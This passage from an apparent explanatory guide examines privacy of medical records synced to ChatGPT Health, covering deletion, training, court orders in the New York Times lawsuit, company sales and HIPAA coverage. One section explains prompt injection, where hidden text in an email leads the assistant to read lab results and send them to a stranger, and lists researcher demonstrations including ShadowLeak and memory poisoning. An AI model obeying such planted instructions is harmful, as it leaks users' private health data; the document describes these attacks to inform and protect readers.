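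Clearing the notes may not hide the treatment. If Dana takes lithium, a common drug for bipolar disorder, it will be on her medication list. She can clear medications too, but people who take lithium need regular blood tests to check its level, and those results arrive along with her cholesterol. A doctor would infer the treatment from a lithium level at once, and so would ChatGPT. To withhold the lithium result, she would need to select individual results, which the portal's categories don't allow.

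Some notes don't reach ChatGPT, whatever Dana selects. HIPAA gives patients no right of access to psychotherapy notes, which are a therapist's own notes on what a patient said in a session, kept separate from the main record. The definition excludes diagnoses, prescriptions, treatment plans and progress summaries, which most people would also think of as psychiatric notes. b.well says some sources also withhold information they consider especially sensitive. This could protect Dana, but she can't control it and may not know it happened.

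If the psychiatrist works at a different hospital, Dana can choose not to connect it. Whether that keeps those records out depends on how the search for records works. b.well also offers a method that lets people prove their identity once instead of logging in to each portal, and then looks for their records across a national exchange network. Such a search could find a clinic that Dana had forgotten or meant to leave out. The current ChatGPT help page describes only searching for a provider and signing in.

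If she tries to remove information after the sync by marking a condition or medicine as no longer current in her Health profile, the synced record stays in place. OpenAI describes no way to delete one synced record and keep the rest, so the surest way to share only one cholesterol result is to type it in.

### Disconnecting, deleting and closing the account

People who want their data back out of ChatGPT have four main options.

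| Action | What OpenAI deletes, and when | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a source | The data synced from it, within 30 days | Chats that mention the data, memories, other sources and the hospital's record |
| Deleting a chat | The conversation, normally within 30 days | Synced data, and memories that came from the chat |
| Deleting a memory | The saved note | The chat it came from, and synced data |
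| Closing the account | The account's data, normally within 30 days | The hospital's record, and anything the user has sent to other people or apps |

The 30-day limits have exceptions. OpenAI may keep a chat longer if the chat has been de-identified, and a court order can suspend deletion. Axios reported in January that news organisations suing OpenAI had obtained logs that included temporary chats, which users had expected to disappear. The help page and the privacy notice give no deadline for deleting memories. In 2025, OpenAI's general page on memory allowed the company to keep a log of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

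Removing the app in the hospital's portal is different from disconnecting in ChatGPT. It stops new information from reaching ChatGPT, but OpenAI keeps the whole history already synced. The same applies when access expires. ChatGPT then offers to reconnect, and OpenAI does not say that it deletes the old data.

In *With New Tech Comes Curiosity and Questions*, Jill DeGraff, who heads regulatory affairs at b.well, treats disconnecting a source and deleting its data as separate choices. OpenAI combines them, which is safer for people who would forget to delete their data. Users can still keep old results in ChatGPT and stop new ones by revoking access at the hospital.

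If ChatGPT can also consult past chats, removing a piece of information means deleting both the memory and the conversation it came from. OpenAI promises to delete synced data when a user disconnects, but a family history that the user typed into the Health profile is not synced data, and the help page doesn't cover it.

People can use OpenAI's Privacy Portal, instead of searching through menus, to request an export or deletion of their personal data. The November notice says these requests include data used in Health, but it sets no deadline for them.

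### One withdrawal, step by step

On 20 November, Dana gives ChatGPT a year's access to her hospital records. The sync brings in hundreds of items, including her HbA1c of 6.8 percent and an old prescription for an antidepressant. She asks about the HbA1c, and ChatGPT quotes it in its reply, but neither of them ever mentions the antidepressant. ChatGPT also saves a memory that she is cutting down on sugar and, at her request, emails a meal plan to a friend of hers.

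On 1 December she removes the hospital from the Accounts tab. OpenAI has until 31 December to delete the synced copy. The old prescription should then be gone from OpenAI's systems, because it existed nowhere else in ChatGPT. The 6.8 is still in the chat, so she deletes the chat too, which starts another 30-day deletion period. ChatGPT will keep favouring low-sugar menus in its restaurant suggestions until she finds and deletes the memory.

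Dana's friend still has the meal plan, and the hospital still has the original record, as it should. OpenAI doesn't say whether disconnecting in ChatGPT also cancels the app's permission in the hospital's portal, so the portal may still list the app as authorised until next November. Dana should remove it there too.

If she had deleted only the chat, ChatGPT could still have read the 6.8 from her records the next time she asked about breakfast, and written it into a new conversation.

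Closing her account would have deleted the chat, the memory and the synced copy, but also every other conversation she has had with ChatGPT. It would not have removed anything from the friend's inbox or the hospital's records.

### Withdrawing data from a trained model

If Dana had left the model improvement setting on, OpenAI was free to select her chat for training during the 11 days it existed. ChatGPT has no button to remove a chat from the training data after that, and OpenAI does not promise in the privacy notice to remove data from models it has already trained.

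The difficulty is technical as well as legal. OpenAI cannot simply reverse the adjustments that came from Dana's chat, because training on other text changed the same numbers in the model. The only sure way to remove the chat's influence is to train a new model without it, which takes months and a lot of money for a leading model.

Researchers in machine unlearning have looked for methods that take less computation than full retraining. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into separate parts, training a small model on each and combining their answers. To remove one person's data, a company would retrain only the model trained on it. With 20 equal parts, that is about a twentieth of the work. But the method has to be in place before training starts, and it suits a collection of small models much better than a single large model trained on all the data.

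Other methods adjust the finished model so that it stops producing the unwanted text. They need little computing power, but they may hide information without removing it. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several of these methods and found that models still retained about 21 percent of the information meant to be removed. That figure rose to 83 percent after the researchers compressed the models to lower numerical precision, a routine step to make them run faster.

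Deleting the chat can still help with later models. OpenAI replaces its models often, and a conversation it deletes before assembling the next training set cannot go into that set. Deletion does not help if OpenAI has kept a de-identified copy or reuses a dataset that already contains the conversation. Dana would have been better protected if she had turned the setting off before asking her first question.

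## Who else can see the data: staff, vendors, courts and attackers

Separation limits which chats can use a health record, and exclusion from training keeps the record from changing a model. Confidentiality concerns who may read it. A record can have the first two protections and still reach an employee, a vendor, a court or an attacker. For example, Dana's old antidepressant prescription never came up in a chat, and OpenAI does not train its foundation models on synced records, but someone could have read the copy on OpenAI's systems until the company deleted it.

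### What the privacy notice allows

OpenAI's notice of 19 November lists the circumstances in which the company may share personal data with others, and the list makes no exception for synced records.

| Reason for disclosure | Who might receive the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running the service | Suppliers of hosting, cloud computing, customer service and safety monitoring | A support contractor looks into why Dana's lab results won't sync. |
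| A legal obligation, or a good-faith belief that one exists | Courts, police, regulators, opponents in a lawsuit | A judge orders OpenAI to hand over Dana's chats. |
| Safety, fraud, or a breach of OpenAI's terms or the law | Police or other investigators | A user threatens a named person. |
| Protecting OpenAI's rights or limiting its liability | Courts and outside lawyers | A user sues over bad advice, and OpenAI relies on the chat in its defence. |
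| A business transaction | A buyer or merger partner | OpenAI sells its health product. |
| The user's own choice | A person or service the user picks | Dana emails her meal plan to a friend. |

Most consumer privacy policies contain a similar list, and OpenAI could hardly run ChatGPT without suppliers or ignore a valid court order. The broadest item covers users who break OpenAI's terms, because OpenAI decides "in our sole discretion" whether they have done so. In the notice, OpenAI does not promise to warn users before disclosing anything.

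Suppliers must follow OpenAI's instructions and may use the data only to do their job. These rules limit what an honest supplier does with the data, but they don't stop an attacker from breaking into the supplier's systems. In November 2025, an attacker stole data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used for its developer website. The stolen data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no chats. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel after the theft.

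### When OpenAI staff read chats

The notice contains no stricter rule for staff who read health chats, so OpenAI's general rules apply. Authorised staff and contractors can open a chat for abuse, support or legal reasons even after the user has opted out of training. The notice does not cover whether a reviewer who opens a chat can also open the synced record behind it.

In its November 2025 post about the New York Times lawsuit, OpenAI said it was developing security features under which only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". OpenAI does not mention this limit in the current notice.

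Some of these reviews can lead to a police referral. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it sends conversations about harming other people to trained reviewers, who may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to law enforcement. It said it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. In February 2026 it lowered its threshold for referring threats, after it emerged that the company had banned a Canadian mass shooter's account months before the attack without telling the police. A conversation that begins with a question about side effects could therefore reach a reviewer if the user describes violent thoughts after stopping a psychiatric drug.

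Hospitals have the same problem with insiders. In 2008, UCLA Medical Center moved to fire at least 13 employees who had looked at Britney Spears's records without a medical reason. The hospital could identify them because its software logged who opened which record. OpenAI may well keep similar logs, but ChatGPT has no page that shows users who has opened their data.

### Why a chatbot is not a doctor in court

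Asking ChatGPT about a symptom does not create doctor-patient privilege, the legal rule that lets patients keep conversations with their doctors out of court even when they are relevant to the case. Such privileges apply to licensed professionals, and ChatGPT has no licence. Many US states recognise doctor-patient privilege. Federal courts have no general privilege for doctors, but they do recognise one for psychotherapists, which the Supreme Court established in *Jaffee v. Redmond* in 1996.

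In a similar ruling in February 2026, federal judge Jed Rakoff in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold his exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from prosecutors. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass data to others. OpenAI's notice has a similar clause.

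The hospital's own copy of a record keeps whatever protection it had. A privileged conversation with a doctor may lose its privilege once the patient repeats it to ChatGPT, because telling an outsider can sometimes waive the privilege.

Suppose Dana sues a driver who hit her car, claiming that the accident left her constantly tired. His lawyers could ask her for any earlier ChatGPT conversations about tiredness, and she would have to produce the relevant ones from her own account. If she deleted them after deciding to sue, the court could penalise her for destroying evidence. It is safer to delete health chats for privacy before there is a dispute.

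The lawyers could also try to get the chats from OpenAI. EPIC quotes an article from the news site Startup Fortune, which warns that a civil subpoena for such chats faces "far fewer procedural hurdles" than one for a hospital's records. This may be too strong, because a 1986 law, the Stored Communications Act, generally stops email and cloud-storage providers from giving private litigants the contents of messages, and courts may decide that it covers chatbots too. Even if they do, the lawyers could still ask Dana for the chats.

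Police can use a search warrant to obtain user data from a company. In 2022, investigators in Nebraska obtained Facebook messages in which a mother and her teenage daughter discussed abortion pills, and the messages became evidence against both. OpenAI can read ChatGPT conversations, as Facebook could read those messages, so it could also be required to hand over conversations.

### The order to keep deleted chats

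The largest court-ordered disclosures of ChatGPT conversations so far came from copyright lawsuits unrelated to health. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles, and other news organisations and authors brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted access to other people's chats to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work.

Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. But on 13 May 2025, Wang's *Order* (2025) required the company to "preserve and segregate" all chat logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws required it to delete.

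The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most developers using OpenAI's API, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not cover Enterprise or Edu. For more than four months, OpenAI had to keep copies of conversations that users on the covered plans deleted from their accounts, including any about health matters such as a miscarriage.

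OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. In October, it described the remainder as limited data from April to September 2025 and said only a small, audited legal and security team could access it.

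The one exception is that OpenAI must still preserve chats from accounts associated with nearly 90 website domains that the news organisations named, most of them little-known news sites. If an employee of one of those sites connected medical records to a work account, a deleted chat that quoted a lab result could stay in storage.

The news organisations suing OpenAI allege that the company kept deleting chats after the May order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). In July 2026 they asked the court to penalise OpenAI for this and for allegedly hiding its ability to search the logs. An OpenAI spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement to the Associated Press (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). If the news organisations are right, OpenAI deleted some chats as users had asked while telling the public that it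 had to keep them. Users cannot find out whether a particular conversation was deleted or kept.

### The orders to hand chats over

In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations' lawyers 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. This is more intrusive than keeping chats in a locked store. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the conversations as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business customers. The news organisations had first asked for 120 million. In a December filing, OpenAI (2025) also objected to an order to give the same logs to the authors in a related class action.

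OpenAI had offered to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' articles. In a letter that Willison (2025) posted, the company argued that no court would let someone suing Google read the emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. The comparison is partly persuasive, since most of the 20 million conversations presumably had nothing to do with newspapers. But the plaintiffs had reason to want the unrelated conversations too. They needed to know how common copying was, and a search designed by OpenAI might miss some of it.

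District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, two days before ChatGPT Health launched. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents. The law firm Pearl Cohen lists the safeguards he relied on: the cut from billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting who outside the case can see the material. Stein also wrote that users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose phones are tapped, because they had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI.

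The plaintiffs said an AI tool had blacked out more than 19 billion items in the first version OpenAI produced, over a thousand per conversation. Wang called that version "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January.

On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. These predate a filter that OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* that the parties still had to work out privacy safeguards. OpenAI later told the news organisations that they had been able to inspect the largest part, a set of 78 million, since April 2025.

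News Plaintiffs state that OpenAI had assembled the 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023 for its own tests of copied text. OpenAI may keep de-identified chats past its usual 30-day limit, so a user who deleted one of those conversations in 2024 could not count on the copy being deleted too.

OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* confirms that the company complied with the order for 20 million chats. On 2 November 2026, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the underlying copyright question.

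### What the orders mean for health chats

The conversations that OpenAI produced all predate January 2026, so they cannot contain connected data, but they almost certainly contain ordinary health chats. OpenAI reported that month that more than 5 percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide were about healthcare. If the share was similar in the sample, about a million of the 20 million conversations were about health.

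The risk to any one user was small. OpenAI had tens of billions of consumer conversations, so the chance that a given chat was in the sample was well below 1 percent. The lawyers were also looking for newspaper articles, and someone who came across a chat about an illness would usually not know who wrote it.

But a chat can still describe someone's illness after the identifying details are removed. The November 2025 news report *OpenAI slams court order* quotes a filing in which OpenAI warned that its process was not meant to remove information that is "non-identifying but may nonetheless be private". The school bus driver with Addison's disease from the earlier example could still be recognisable. SAN's *HIPAA promised to keep your medical data secret* reports that AI can now identify patients from their medical notes even when the names have been removed. The protective order is a better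 safeguard because it forbids the lawyers from using the chats for anything outside the case.

Stein's reasoning could easily extend to connected data, which people also share with OpenAI voluntarily. A copyright plaintiff would struggle to show why it needed users' blood test results. In a lawsuit over dangerous medical advice, however, health conversations would be the main evidence, and the plaintiffs might ask for a large sample to show how often ChatGPT gave others the same advice. Removing identifying details would be harder in such a case, because experts would need to see the age, drugs and diagnoses that make a patient recognisable.

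### OpenAI's proposal for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an "AI privilege" in June 2025, while the company was fighting the order to keep deleted chats. He argued that talking to an AI should be like talking to a doctor or a lawyer. The privilege is still only a proposal, but in September he wrote that OpenAI was pressing policymakers for it, with exceptions for threats to someone's life, plans to harm others and large-scale dangers such as a major cyberattack.

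The best argument for it is that people already tell ChatGPT what they would tell a doctor, often because they can't get an appointment. If they fear that a former spouse's lawyer will read the conversation, they may leave out their drinking or their depression and get worse advice. Legislatures created the doctor-patient privilege for much the same reason.

A privilege also keeps relevant evidence from people who may need it, including patients whom a chatbot has harmed. In exchange for privilege, doctors accept licensing, a duty of confidentiality and the risk of losing the right to practise. OpenAI has an interest in a privilege because it would make the company's logs harder to obtain in lawsuits against it. If the privilege belonged to users, they could waive it to sue OpenAI, which would partly answer that objection. It would still not address staff access, training or a sale of the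 company, because a privilege only governs what a court can demand.

### What happens to health data when a company is sold

OpenAI says it does not sell personal data, but a buyer of the business could still receive it. For example, when the DNA-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, its most valuable asset was genetic data from about 15 million customers. Its privacy policy had warned that a bankruptcy or sale could transfer customers' data to a new owner.

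The drugmaker Regeneron first agreed to buy 23andMe for $256 million. Twenty-seven states and the District of Columbia argued in court that the sale needed each customer's explicit consent, and the court appointed an ombudsman to examine the privacy risks. By June, about 1.9 million customers had asked the company to delete their data. A nonprofit led by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, won the bidding with $305 million. It agreed to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data at any time. The judge approved the sale in late June without requiring every customer's consent.

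The outcome was fairly good for customers, but much of that was due to who won the auction and to pressure from the states. US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data when the company's privacy policy promised not to transfer it. OpenAI's notice allows transfers in a business transaction, so those restrictions would probably not apply.

Bankruptcy seems unlikely for OpenAI, which its opponents in court describe as worth a trillion dollars. A merger or the sale of one product seems more likely, and either might not involve a judge or an ombudsman. ChatGPT users have an advantage over 23andMe's customers because they can disconnect a hospital in a few taps, but they would have to hear about the deal and disconnect before the transfer.

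### How hidden instructions can leak data

Attackers could steal data without breaking into OpenAI's servers if they can trick ChatGPT into sending it. When ChatGPT reads a web page or an email, the model receives the text together with the user's request. It is supposed to treat the text as material to work on, but it can't always distinguish that material from instructions. An attacker can therefore hide a command in the page, for instance in white letters on a white background, and the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

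The danger depends on what else ChatGPT can access. Suppose Dana has connected her hospital and her email, and asks for a summary of the week's messages. One message contains hidden instructions to look up her lab results and send them to a stranger. If ChatGPT obeys, it reads the results through the Health plugin and sends them by another route, both of which she has authorised. Encryption would not prevent this, because ChatGPT has permission to read the data.

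Before the July redesign, an email plugin in an ordinary chat could not reach Health, so the change made Health less secure. This gives Dana another reason to set Health to "Always ask", since an unexpected request to read her records would then trigger a prompt.

Researchers have repeatedly shown that such leaks were possible in ChatGPT:

- In August 2025, the security company Zenity used a document with hidden instructions to extract secrets from a connected Google Drive. OpenAI blocked the technique.
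- In September 2025, Radware described ShadowLeak, in which a single email caused ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to send out personal details from a Gmail inbox. The victim did not have to click on anything, and the data left from OpenAI's servers, where the victim's own security software could not see it. OpenAI had already fixed the flaw.
- In November 2025, Tenable reported seven weaknesses, some of which let text on a web page influence what ChatGPT saved to memory. OpenAI had fixed some of them by then.
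- On 8 January 2026, the day after ChatGPT Health launched, Radware published a way around the ShadowLeak fix. The new attack could also plant an instruction in memory, so that the leak carried on in later chats. OpenAI had closed it in December.
- In March 2026, Check Point disclosed a hidden route out of the environment where ChatGPT runs code. Its demonstration used a custom chatbot that posed as a personal doctor and leaked details from a patient's uploaded lab results. OpenAI had fixed the flaw in February.

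All five were demonstrations by researchers, and none used the Health plugin. OpenAI fixed most of the flaws before they became public. But the second Radware attack bypassed an earlier fix within months, and OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. In February 2026 it introduced Lockdown Mode, which limits the ways ChatGPT can send data to outside systems, and offered it first to organisations.

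Agents such as Dots increase the risk because they read pages and messages while nobody is watching. A person might notice that ChatGPT had opened a medical record to summarise a newsletter, but if an agent did this overnight, its owner would see only the finished summary.

### Has anyone stolen connected health data?

No breach of connected health data in ChatGPT is publicly known as of early December 2026. OpenAI has had smaller failures involving other data. In March 2023, for example, a bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats and exposed payment details of about 1.2 percent of the Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window.

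The clean record is short because most users could not connect anything before late July. Breaches can also go unnoticed for months. Attackers began breaking into 23andMe accounts in April 2023 with passwords stolen from other websites. The company did not discover this until October, by which time the attackers had information on 6.9 million people. The same method would work on a ChatGPT account whose owner reuses a password and has not turned on multi-factor authentication. The intruder could then read the synced records in the Health tab without tricking the model.

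## Why HIPAA does not cover records held in ChatGPT

Whether the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) covers a record depends on who holds it and on whose behalf, and the record's sensitivity makes almost no difference. If a thief copied Dana's HbA1c result from her hospital's servers, HIPAA would normally require the hospital to tell her, but it would require nothing of OpenAI if the thief took the same result from ChatGPT.

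### Whom HIPAA binds

Congress passed HIPAA partly to standardise electronic insurance claims, and its privacy rules still reflect how the insurance system is organised. *§ 160.102 Applicability*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), applies the rules to three groups of covered entities and some of the rules to their business associates.

HIPAA's covered entities are health plans, claims clearinghouses and certain health care providers. Health plans include private insurers, Medicare and Medicaid. Clearinghouses convert billing data to or from the standard formats that insurers use. A provider is a covered entity only if it sends health information electronically as part of a standard transaction, such as an insurance claim. HIPAA therefore covers a dentist who files claims online but not a psychotherapist who takes only cash and never deals with insurers, even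 though the psychotherapist's notes may be more sensitive.

A business associate is an outside person or company that handles protected health information on behalf of a covered entity, according to eCFR's *§ 160.103 Definitions*. Examples include billing firms and companies that host hospitals' records. The definition also covers subcontractors and anyone who offers patients a personal health record "on behalf of a covered entity". ChatGPT's Health tab looks a lot like a personal health record, so whether OpenAI counts as a business associate depends largely on whether it runs the tab for hospitals or for patients.

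Protected health information is information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person, or reasonably could. It qualifies only if a provider, health plan, employer or clearinghouse created or received it. The definition excludes employment records that a covered entity holds as an employer. If a nurse has her blood tested at the hospital where she works, HIPAA protects the result in her medical chart but not a copy in her personnel file.

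### What HIPAA requires

A covered entity may use or disclose protected health information only in ways that HIPAA permits or requires. Most other uses, including most marketing and any sale of the data, need the patient's written authorisation. Even for a permitted use, the covered entity must usually limit the information to the minimum necessary. A billing clerk who needs the code for Dana's blood test should not also receive her psychiatric notes. This limit does not apply when a doctor requests records to treat her.

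For electronic records, HIPAA also requires security measures, such as assessing risks, controlling who can open a record and logging activity. After a breach, the covered entity must notify patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it. Patients can get copies of their records, normally within 30 days, and request corrections.

Business associates must follow the security rules too, and report breaches to the covered entity. They may use patient information only as HIPAA and their business associate agreement (BAA) allow.

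Patients cannot sue under HIPAA itself. They can complain to the HHS Office for Civil Rights, which can investigate and impose penalties.

### The argument that OpenAI falls outside

The case for non-coverage has three premises and a conclusion:

1. HIPAA's privacy, security and breach rules bind only covered entities and business associates.
2. OpenAI is not a covered entity.
3. OpenAI does not act as a business associate when it holds connected data for a consumer.
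4. HIPAA therefore does not bind OpenAI in its handling of that data.

In its commentary on the rule, reproduced in the law firm Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, HHS acknowledged that many other organisations use identifiable health information, but said the statute gave it jurisdiction over only the three groups.

Even if OpenAI counted as a health care provider, that alone would not make it a covered entity. It would also have to send health information in a standard transaction, and it charges Dana's credit card, not her insurer. OpenAI could arguably be a provider because the regulations define health care broadly, including any "counseling, service, assessment, or procedure" concerning a person's physical or mental condition. ChatGPT's explanation of a blood test could arguably count as an assessment, even though OpenAI says Health is not for diagnosis or treatment.

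In *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI*, the law firm Rivkin Radler writes that OpenAI is neither a covered entity nor a business associate. This is right for ChatGPT Health but too broad for the company as a whole, because OpenAI is a business associate for some of its other customers. It is not one when it handles Dana's connected data, because it is working for her and her hospital has not hired it.

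HHS takes the same view in its guidance on apps that patients choose. Once such an app receives a record at the patient's direction, HIPAA no longer protects the information in the app, unless the developer is itself a covered entity or business associate. A developer does not become a business associate by passing records along at a patient's request, even if it has agreed to the hospital's terms for using the data connection. The hospital is not liable under HIPAA if the app later suffers a breach, and it must generally send the records even if the app stores them unencrypted.

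OpenAI has also said that HIPAA does not cover ChatGPT Health, though less plainly over time. On the help page for the January design, it wrote that HIPAA did not apply to "consumer health products like ChatGPT Health". On the current page, it says that Health is not for clinical use or use by covered entities, and that OpenAI does not offer a business associate agreement (BAA) for it. The OpenAI privacy notice of 19 November does not mention HIPAA.

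Health has no business associate agreement (BAA) because it falls outside HIPAA, not the other way around. Whether a company is a business associate depends on what it does and for whom, not on whether it has signed a contract. If a hospital hired OpenAI to analyse patients' charts without signing a BAA, OpenAI would still be a business associate, and the hospital would be violating HIPAA.

### One lab report under two sets of rules

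Syncing a medical record to ChatGPT Health gives OpenAI a second copy, while the hospital keeps the original and must protect it exactly as before. In January, Sara Geoghegan of EPIC said that sharing records with ChatGPT Health "would remove" their HIPAA protection. In July, Startup Fortune used the headline *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA*, which EPIC reposted. Both are right to worry about OpenAI's copy, but syncing does not move the original or remove its HIPAA protection.

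Dana's HbA1c report therefore exists under two sets of rules:

| Question | The hospital's original | OpenAI's synced copy |
|---|---|---|
| Does HIPAA apply? | Yes | No |
| Can the holder use it for marketing? | Usually only with Dana's written authorisation | HIPAA sets no limit. OpenAI promises not to target ads with synced data. |
| Can the holder loosen its own rules? | Only down to HIPAA's minimum | Yes, within the limits of other laws |
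| Must the holder tell Dana about a breach? | Generally yes, within 60 days of discovery | Not under HIPAA |
| Can Dana get a copy? | Yes, normally within 30 days | HIPAA gives no right, but she can view it in the Health tab and request an export |
| Can she correct a mistake? | She can request an amendment, and the hospital must explain a refusal | She can edit her Health profile but not the synced record |
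| Can she delete it? | HIPAA gives no right to deletion | Yes, OpenAI deletes it within 30 days after she disconnects the source |

Deletion is the only row where Dana has more control over OpenAI's copy than over the hospital's. Hospitals need old records for later treatment and often have a legal duty to keep them, so a general right to delete them would cause problems.

The result still fits the definition of protected health information, since a hospital created it and it identifies Dana. But OpenAI's copy isn't protected, because HIPAA's duties fall on covered entities and business associates, and OpenAI is neither here. If she gave a friend a printout, the friend would have no HIPAA duties either.

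Information that starts out in ChatGPT can also come under HIPAA later. HIPAA does not protect Dana's remark in the chat about being thirsty. If she repeats it to her doctor, who writes it in her chart, HIPAA protects the doctor's note but still does not protect the chat.

### A doctor who uses ChatGPT for Healthcare

OpenAI began offering ChatGPT for Healthcare, its version for hospitals and other care organisations, the day after it launched ChatGPT Health. The names are easy to confuse. The law firm Epstein Becker Green wrote that several major hospitals were rolling out ChatGPT Health to their teams, but they were using ChatGPT for Healthcare. AJMC (2026) lists AdventHealth, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and Cedars-Sinai among these hospitals.

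Suppose Dana's hospital has signed a BAA for this product. Her doctor can then use a plugin to read her chart from the hospital's Epic system, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare* explains. OpenAI handles that information for the hospital, so it is a business associate and HIPAA applies. HIPAA does not cover the synced copy of the same result in Dana's own ChatGPT account. OpenAI could therefore hold two copies of her 6.8 result and have different legal duties for each.

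Under a 2024 version of OpenAI's standard healthcare agreement, OpenAI may not use patient information in ways that would violate HIPAA's privacy rule if the hospital did so, with exceptions such as running OpenAI's own business. It must follow the security rule, report breaches to the hospital and hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions. It must also give HHS access to its records on the use of patient data, which is more outside scrutiny than OpenAI's consumer notice provides for.

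The agreement protects Dana mostly through the hospital. If OpenAI has a breach, it tells the hospital, which then has to tell her. If she asks OpenAI for her information, it forwards the request to the hospital. The agreement also treats everything the hospital sends as the minimum necessary, so the hospital has to decide what to leave out.

OpenAI does not train its models on content from ChatGPT for Healthcare. The agreement and HIPAA both limit what it may do, so it could not change this just by revising a privacy notice. Training a general model on identifiable patient records for OpenAI's own benefit would probably require each patient's written authorisation. In November, OpenAI changed the training rule for the consumer product by revising its notice.

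Some features fall outside the agreement even for hospitals. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists improved memory, which draws on a user's past chats, as not covered. The feature is off by default, and OpenAI tells hospital staff not to enter protected health information when using it. Consumers, however, can have memory and Health on together, which OpenAI presents as a convenience. OpenAI doesn't explain why improved memory remains outside the agreement, so its exclusion doesn't prove that the feature is unsafe.

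The BAA also covers only certain accounts. ChatGPT Business and consumer plans such as Free, Plus and Pro are not eligible. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, a doctor with an individual account can use a separate product and sign an agreement under Settings > Agreements, but must not enter patient information before signing. A doctor who pastes Dana's chart into a personal Plus account would probably violate HIPAA, even with model training turned off.

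A hospital remains responsible for how its staff use the product even after it signs a contract with OpenAI, so the contract alone doesn't ensure HIPAA compliance. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) requires hospitals to check that each new user is allowed to see patient information and forbids staff from putting that information in support tickets. Even with HIPAA coverage, OpenAI by default keeps a hospital's content for as long as the contract lasts.

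Dana cannot get this version of ChatGPT through her hospital, because OpenAI does not let hospitals create accounts for patients or their families. The hospital could build its own patient chatbot with OpenAI's models under a BAA. Dana could then ask the same model the same question about her HbA1c, and HIPAA would protect the conversation because the hospital would be providing the chatbot.

### A hospital that recommends ChatGPT or builds it in

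A hospital can encourage patients to use an app without hiring its developer. In HHS's *Health App Use Scenarios & HIPAA* (2016), a doctor tells a patient that his BMI is too high and recommends a diet app. The patient downloads it and later sends the doctor a summary. HHS concludes that the developer is not a business associate, because the doctor trusts the app but has not hired the developer to handle patient information. The developer is still not a business associate if it sets up a secure data link with the provider at the patient's request, even if data flows both ways.

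HHS reaches the opposite conclusion when a provider contracts with the developer for patient management, because the developer is then doing part of the provider's work. In HHS's example, the service includes health counselling, food and exercise monitoring, and patient messaging, and whatever patients enter goes automatically into the provider's records.

If Dana's doctor suggests asking ChatGPT about her result, HIPAA still does not cover OpenAI's copy. A "Connect to ChatGPT" button in the hospital's portal would probably not change that, as long as Dana chose whether to press it and OpenAI still provided the service to her. But if the hospital paid OpenAI to coach patients with diabetes and send back weekly reports, OpenAI would be a business associate for that programme. OpenAI does not offer the consumer product for that kind of work.

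It is harder to tell whether HIPAA applies when a hospital buys Plus subscriptions for its patients but receives none of their data. HHS tells developers to consider whether a covered entity pays for the service, which points towards coverage, and whether the patient chose the app independently and controls where the data goes. Payment alone is probably not enough, because the definition of a business associate requires the company to handle information on the hospital's behalf. HHS warns that different facts may change the answer, so a cautious hospital would want a business associate agreement (BAA), which OpenAI does not sell with Plus.

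These arrangements could look identical on Dana's phone. She could not tell from her hospital's logo whether HIPAA applies, so she would have to ask whether the hospital provides the service and has a BAA with the company that runs it.

### Records from One Medical and other sources

One Medical is a covered entity because it treats patients and bills insurers, so HIPAA protects its records even though Amazon owns the company. When Dana connects One Medical to ChatGPT, HIPAA still protects the records One Medical holds but not OpenAI's copy, just as with a hospital.

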